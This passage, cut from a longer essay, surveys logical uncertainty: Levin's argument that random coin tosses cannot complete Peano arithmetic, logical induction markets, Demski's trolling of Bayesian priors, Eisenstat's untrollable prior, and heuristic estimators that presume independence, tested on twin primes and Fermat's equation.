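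Levin's *Forbidden Information* derives the zero probability from two earlier results. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a program that tosses coins has a positive chance of producing a particular infinite sequence, another program can produce that sequence without coins. After some finite run of tosses, well over half of the possible continuations must lead to the sequence, so the second program can start from that run, simulate the continuations and output the digit that most of them produce at each position.

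Frank Stephan proved the other result in 2006. It concerns sequences that are random in a strict sense, which coin tosses satisfy with probability 1. If a program can compute a completion of PA from such a sequence, some program can also use the sequence to solve the halting problem, which is to determine which programs eventually stop. So if coin tosses had a positive chance of yielding a completion, they would also have a positive chance of yielding the list of answers to the halting problem. Because that list is one particular sequence, a program could then produce it without coins, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

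Levin stresses that Gödel's theorem alone doesn't rule out completing a theory by chance. No program can complete certain artificial theories, but random choices between pairs of axioms complete them with probability 99 per cent. For example, such a theory might describe an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and forbid any beginning that has a program more than seven bits shorter than itself. Any computable sequence eventually breaks this rule, because a program for a longer beginning needs only a few more bits to specify where to stop. If we count only programs that mark their own end, coin tosses break the rule with a probability below 1 per cent. Random guessing can therefore succeed even when a theory leaves sentences undecided, but PA is hard to complete because of how its sentences depend on one another.

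Sequences that each look random can contain unobtainable information when combined. Barmpalias and Wang (2022), in *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic*, call a sequence deep if no randomised algorithm has a non-trivial chance of producing it. The halting problem is deep and random sequences are not, yet every random sequence can be interleaved with some other random sequence to make a deep one. The idea resembles a simple cipher in which we toss a coin for each answer to the halting problem and reverse the answer if the coin lands heads. The record of tosses looks random, and so does the list of altered answers, but we can recover the original answers from the two together. Two independent sets of coin tosses would not work, because the second list has to depend on the first.

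Levin also argues more broadly against Gödel's view that mathematicians might keep finding new axioms evident, in a way no machine can imitate, and so eventually settle every clear question. His argument uses a measure of the information that two sequences share, roughly the number of bits we save by describing them together. Neither computation nor randomness can create a significant amount of shared information with a specific sequence. But every completion of PA shares an unlimited amount with certain specific sequences, such as the binary digits of the probability that a random program stops. If a completion answers all questions of n bits, it contains nearly all the information in about the first n of these digits.

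No single program can extract the digits from every completion, because it would also need the length of the shortest description of the answers. Levin compares the digits to a password that nobody can guess. But to apply the theorem to human insight, Levin has to assume that no physical process gives us substantial information about such a sequence. The assumption is plausible, but someone who shared Gödel's hopes for mathematical intuition would deny it.

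The Demski process makes random choices but still draws a complete theory with probability 1, because a halting oracle gives it a correct answer about consistency after every draw. Coin tosses alone do not provide this information. Without the oracle, a program can only guess the answers from limited searches, and it may later have to revise any finite part of its theory.

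## Markets and other replacements for a neutral prior, 2016 to 2026

A program that converges to a coherent prior over PA may give poor probabilities for an arbitrarily long time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the question of which distribution an agent should start from with a requirement that the agent revise its probabilities every day so that no bettor with limited computing power can exploit them.

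### Sentences as shares

"Logical Induction" (2016) treats a sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell the share. Each day the agent also receives a finite set of theorems, such as every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters on day n.

A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. It must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. We value its holdings under every truth assignment that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

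If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the theorem has been proved.

### A price stuck at one half

Now take an endless sequence of sentences, each of which PA eventually proves or refutes. Suppose 30 per cent of them are true and no efficient rule picks out a subsequence with a different share, but the market prices each one at 1/2 until PA settles it. A trader can sell one share, wait until the stock of theorems settles that sentence, and then sell a share of a later one. It gains 50 cents on each false sentence and loses 50 cents on each true one. If a share F of the first k sentences it sells are true, its profit in dollars is

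$$k \left( \tfrac{1}{2} - F \right),$$

which comes to about 200 dollars after a thousand sales. A bad start can't ruin the scheme. If the first ten sentences are all true, the trader is 5 dollars down, but F tends to 0.3, so the losses have a limit and the gains do not.

A trader must wait for its earlier sales to settle before selling again. If it sells every day while proofs take longer and longer to arrive, its unsettled sales accumulate. Some truth assignment that the theorems have not yet excluded makes all the unsettled sentences it sold true, so its possible loss has no bound.

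On average, a buyer breaks even at a price of 0.3 and profits below it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 0.3. By the same theorem, "this digit of π is a 7" has a price near 1/10 for digits extremely far into the expansion, provided no efficient rule predicts them. If the first digits in the Benford test are equally unpredictable, their prices must also approach the right frequency.

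The share of true sentences in a sequence may never settle to a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence divided into groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each group has its own remote digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. The latest complete group always makes up about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so the share of truths keeps swinging. If the digits are hard to predict, the market price of the sentences still approaches 1/2.

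### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Traders must vary their orders continuously with the prices. The seller in the example could sell nothing at 0.35, a full share at 0.40, and a proportionate amount in between. This matters for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. A trader that bought below 0.50 and sold at 0.50 or above would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does not trade.

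In a comment on Yuan's post about the paper, Oscar Cunningham explains how the algorithm uses this. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm, gives each a weight, and sets prices at which the firm places no orders. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The firm neither gains nor loses, and it is designed to be able to exploit any market that one of its traders could. In practice the algorithm adds traders to the firm day by day.

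### How it does on the four tests

The prices converge, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. Their limit is coherent, but on a given day "A and B" may cost more than A. Along any efficiently computable sequence of such pairs, the excess must shrink to zero.

Long conjunctions also keep enough probability. Suppose the price of an independent sentence X tended to 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but after k purchases its shares would be worth k dollars if X were true, and PA never disproves X. The price therefore cannot tend to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to any infinite list of axioms that a program can generate and that is consistent with what the agent accepts. In the limit, the whole list has a positive probability.

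Learning from examples works for frequencies and for many patterns. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even when its proof is far too long to find by then. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. General laws are harder to learn. No computable process with a coherent limit, including this one, comes to believe every true Π1 sentence.

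A program can calculate each day's prices exactly, but their limit is only limit computable, which is the best level of computability a coherent prior over PA can reach.

The choice of language matters less for markets than for uniform priors, at least for sentences that PA settles. Under a uniform prior, an agent whose only digit word is "7" would start at 1/2, while an agent with ten digit words would start at 1/10. If both agents were markets, their prices would have to approach 1/10, because the same trader could profit from any other price. PA never proves or refutes an independent sentence, so bets on it are never settled and two markets need not agree on its price.

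The criterion permits different limits. Take a predicate Q that no axiom mentions. By the result on infinite lists, every permitted limit gives "1 to n all have Q" at least some fixed probability ε > 0, however large n is. These numbers can have or lack Q in 2ⁿ combinations, so once 2⁻ⁿ is less than ε, the combinations can't all have equal weight, and some other combination must have a probability below 2⁻ⁿ. Exchanging "has Q" and "lacks Q" for the numbers on which the two combinations differ gives a relabelled market that also satisfies the criterion, but its limit swaps their probabilities.

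### What the criterion does not promise

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies the criterion. A market that priced every sentence at 1/2, including theorems and contradictions, for the first 10^100 days and then switched to the algorithm's prices would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't determine what an agent should believe about a digit of π on any given day.

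The actual algorithm presumably does better than that, but the paper gives no useful bound on how soon its prices become good. The algorithm has to simulate an ever longer list of traders and cannot focus its computation on the one sentence a user cares about. Its early prices also depend on the order and weights of the traders, much as Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal computer. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

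### Misleading an agent with true theorems

A logical inductor changes its prices through trading rather than by conditioning a fixed prior on each theorem. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) that an agent with an ordinary computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" can be manipulated if it conditions on theorems as they arrive. A "troll" who proves only true things, but chooses which ones, can push the agent's probability for an undecided sentence up and down without end.

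Let X be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some theorem t of PA must have a probability of at most 1/2 given X. Otherwise, comparing each sentence's probability given X with 1/2 would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, and no program can do that. The troll proves "X implies t", which is a theorem because t is. Conditioning on it removes the cases where X is true and t is false, which make up at least half of X's probability. It removes none of the cases where X is false. The odds of X, meaning P(X) divided by P(not X), therefore fall by at least half:

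$$\frac{P(X \wedge t)}{P(\neg X)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)}.$$

Using the same trick with "not X" at least doubles the odds. The table shows one possible sequence, in which each new theorem has a probability of exactly 1/2 in the cases that matter.

| What the troll proves next | Odds of X | P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| X implies t₁ | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |
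| X implies t₂ | 1 to 4 | 1/5 |
| X implies t₃ | 1 to 8 | 1/9 |
| "Not X" implies each of six more theorems | 8 to 1 | 8/9 |
| X implies each of seven more theorems | 1 to 16 | 1/17 |

The first three steps match the fall in the probability that Manfred's robot gave its lemma L as it found more consequences of L. The robot had only nineteen consequences to find, but the troll can always produce another. None of these implications is evidence about X, since each t is true whether or not X is. If the troll had proved t₁ first, the agent would have learned nothing from "X implies t₁".

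Demski compares this to the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who learns that the axiom of choice implies this may doubt the axiom. That reaction seems reasonable for a single surprising consequence, but it becomes a problem when it can be repeated at will.

Conditioning on "t is provable" instead of on t leaves a similar problem. PA may later settle the sentence, so the troll can make the agent almost certain of something that turns out to be false. Demski worried less about enemies than about agents that mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unlucky order. One reader pointed out that if a mirror-image proof always followed immediately, the probability would only fluctuate within a range, which might be good enough.

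Someone at MIRI suggested that the agent should consider how its source selects theorems. A person who sees only blue balls from a pit will draw different conclusions if a friend is picking them out deliberately. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski sketched an argument that trolling is fairly easy, which blocks some ways around the problem. Even if each of the troll's theorems cuts the odds by only 1 per cent, about 460 are enough to divide them by a hundred.

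### Eisenstat's prior

By early 2018 Sam Eisenstat had found a computable prior that resists trolling, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Like the Demski prior, it draws sentences at random. Its distribution μ gives every sentence a positive weight. But Eisenstat's process rejects a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can always check this with a truth table, so the process needs no halting oracle.

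The new idea is to treat the order of the draws as the order in which theorems appear. If the first theorem the agent sees is "X implies t", the agent conditions on that sentence having been drawn first, not just on its being true. The later sentences are still draws from μ.

Suppose that after this theorem only X, t and their negations matter, and that all four have equal weight. If the next draw is X, then X is true. If it is "not X" or "not t", then X is false. If it is t, X is still open and has an even chance. The probability of X is therefore

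$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{8},$$

compared with the 1/3 in the table. More importantly, the probability has a floor. As long as X remains consistent with what the agent has seen, X might be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(X). In the same way, it is at most 1 − μ(not X) while X is undecided. If μ(X) is 1/8, no series of implications can bring the probability down to 1/9, which the troll in the table reached in three steps.

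A program can also calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. If X and its negation each have a weight of 0.01, every draw has at least a 2 per cent chance of settling X while it is open. The chance that X is still open after 500 draws is at most about 1 in 24,000, so ignoring longer sequences barely changes the calculated probability. This does not conflict with the proof that no coherent prior over PA is computable, because before the agent sees any theorems, it follows only the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

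The probabilities converge, whatever the order of the theorems. Some finite set of sentences is so large that a series of draws will almost certainly produce X or "not X" before anything outside the set. The sentences in this set have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some day the theorems exclude no more combinations. A later theorem can affect the probability of X only through sentences outside the set, which have little effect. The limit depends only on which theorems eventually appear, and it is coherent if all the theorems of PA do. Kosoy could not establish convergence for the coin-flip prior, which lacks the fixed weights used in this argument.

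Readers of Demski's cartoon version, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), found limits to this success. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 0.01. For any other sentence, the floor does not stop a troll from pushing the probability below 1 per cent. The agent also never learns that it is dealing with a troll, and after a thousand selected theorems it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ. One commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty". The method also makes the choice of μ important, and PA does not determine that choice.

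Demski still regarded logical induction, which also resists trolling, as the gold standard. Eisenstat's prior is a real Bayesian prior, but it guarantees much less about learning patterns than logical induction does.

### Adding patterns to Eisenstat's prior

In a follow-up, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel tried to add some of that learning. Appel had given up the modified Demski prior's positive probability for infinite lists and so needed another way to represent trust in a program.

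Appel's process draws programs that inspect a finite list of sentences and accept or reject it within a known time. For example, a program might reject any list that contains both "program T prints A" and "not A", which expresses trust in T without predicting what T will print. At each step, the process drops programs that exceed their time limit, reject the sentences so far, or reject both ways of continuing. It then draws a sentence A, chooses between A and "not A" with probabilities that depend on the total weight of the programs favouring each, and drops the programs that favoured the other option. If the theorems of PA obey some quickly checkable rule forever, the program for that rule is never dropped, while competing programs keep losing weight.

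Appel soon found that a rule may allow every step so far and then allow neither A nor "not A", because an earlier choice had already led to a hidden contradiction. The process then drops the rule, so an agent that looks far enough ahead becomes nearly certain that a rule it has seen hold without exception will one day stop holding. Appel suggested letting the process halt in such cases and rescaling the remaining probabilities, but left the problem open.

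### Presuming independence

In the discussion of Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield complained that logical induction did little to explain how mathematicians reach a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, replied that the market's prices will come to reflect any analogy between two sequences of sentences that an efficient program can detect. But a kind of reasoning gains influence over the prices through its record of success, and mathematicians often find an argument persuasive before it has any record.

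*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies one such kind of argument. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) and know nothing about how A and B are related, we provisionally multiply the estimates to get one for P(A ∧ B), and revise it when someone points out a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had already described this rule, and the paper aims to make it precise.

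The first example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. About 1 in ln N numbers near N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Near 10,000, that is about one pair per hundred numbers. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with all the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30 per cent.

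The same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. That probability falls to 0 once we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities measure only what might happen by chance, not the effect of connections nobody has noticed.

### Fermat's equation as a test

Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, allows us to compare such estimates with the truth. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Fix a and consider the aⁿ numbers just above aⁿ. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ with b no larger than a, and a number proportional to a are perfect nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is proportional to

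$$a^n \cdot \frac{a}{a^n} \cdot \frac{a}{a^n} = \frac{1}{a^{n-2}}.$$

Summed over all a, this is finite for n = 4 and infinite for n = 3. Christiano and colleagues get a 2.8 per cent chance of a solution for n = 4 and 0.14 per cent for n = 5. Checking a = 6 by hand lowers the n = 4 figure to 2.3 per cent. Noticing that every multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7 per cent, and considering remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. After checking a modest number of cases, they are 99.99 per cent confident that no solution exists. A uniform prior that treated each exponent as an undecided sentence would have stayed at 1/2.

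For n = 3 the method fails, since it assigns probability 1 to the existence of a solution. It predicts about three solutions up to a million, but a search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. Once we know this and have checked the small cases, the probability drops from 1 to 0.

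Such a reversal is unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, but the heuristic predicts that there are infinitely many and that they are very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. The guess for a constant should be that constant, and the guess for a sum should be the sum of the guesses. Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimator should not return a negative guess. Adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering arguments, should not change the guess. The guess for a product should be the product of the guesses unless some argument connects the factors. In 2022 they knew of no estimator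 that met all these requirements.

One simple replacement for a neutral prior is to guess the midpoint between the best proved bounds, but this fails. Let A and B each be 0 or 1. If we can prove nothing more, the midpoint rule gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1 and the rest are 0, so the guesses should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. Keynes's objection therefore applies here too.

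Multiplying at every step also goes wrong, even in a small logical circuit. One of their examples has three random input bits and an output that is 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is 1. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a probability of 3/8, so the estimate for the output is

$$\frac{3}{8} \cdot \frac{5}{8} + \frac{5}{8} \cdot \frac{3}{8} = \frac{30}{64} \approx 0.47.$$

The gates share an input, and only two of the eight possible inputs produce a 1, so the right answer is 1/4. Christiano and colleagues also tried an estimator that tracks whichever correlations are specified in an argument. Its probability estimates were often below 0 or above 1.

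Maximum entropy seems a natural candidate because if we know only P(A) and P(B), the distribution with the greatest entropy makes A and B independent, so the two principles agree. It also gives an answer when we know how each pair of three sentences is related and want the probability of all three, a case that Christiano and colleagues single out as hard. In the circuit, we can treat the definition of every gate as a constraint. Exactly eight assignments of values then remain, one for each input, and weighting them equally gives the correct 1/4. But this requires checking every input, and a circuit with 256 input bits has 2²⁵⁶ of them. An estimator has to be efficient, so the difficulty is finding a shortcut that keeps the coherence of maximum entropy without counting all the possible worlds.

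The probability we assign to an undecided sentence can depend heavily on where we presume independence. For example, the cryptographic function SHA-256 scrambles data into 256 bits, and we can ask whether some 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. A finite search could settle the question, but it would be hopelessly long. A uniform prior over "yes" and "no" gives 1/2. If every output bit behaves like an independent coin toss, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and the probability that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The second answer seems better founded because it is based on how the function works rather than on a list of possible answers.

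Different arguments can still give conflicting estimates. One of the paper's problems is to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit each point in a network once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights on its links. One argument uses the average weight of the links leaving each point, and another uses the average weight of the links arriving there. The two estimates can even have opposite signs. Christiano and colleagues found a way to combine them, but on some kinds of network the result was worse than ignoring both arguments. They traced this to a relationship they had overlooked and corrected for it. An estimator would need a general rule for making such corrections.

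Someone who selects the arguments can mislead an estimator, much as a troll misleads a Bayesian. Even arguments offered in good faith sometimes make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and an estimator guesses 0 for each, a proof that A = 1 raises its estimate of their sum from 0 to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the original estimate was closer.

### Explanations and coincidences

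Christiano and colleagues separate this kind of reasoning from learning by example. A market would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture when first given the argument from independence, though it could learn to give such arguments weight if predictions based on them kept proving accurate. Conversely, a thousand random tests can show that a circuit nearly always outputs 1 without explaining why. They want an estimator that finds the reason in the circuit's structure.

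To gauge how far this would reach, they sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they had to rely on their own sense of what is convincing.

In 2024 Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues proposed the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can infer from the arguments it was given that its estimate is probably too low, the estimate should already have been higher. They found it hard to define this requirement precisely enough to check whether a given estimator meets it.

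Neyman followed in 2025 with a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random-looking circuit should map about 2ⁿ of them to outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be an enormous coincidence if it mapped none of them to such outputs. The conjecture is that every circuit that does this has a short explanation that an efficient program can check, and that for at least 99 per cent of random circuits the program accepts no explanation. This requires much less than a full heuristic estimator, because the program only has to recognise that a circuit has some special structure, not assign probabilities.
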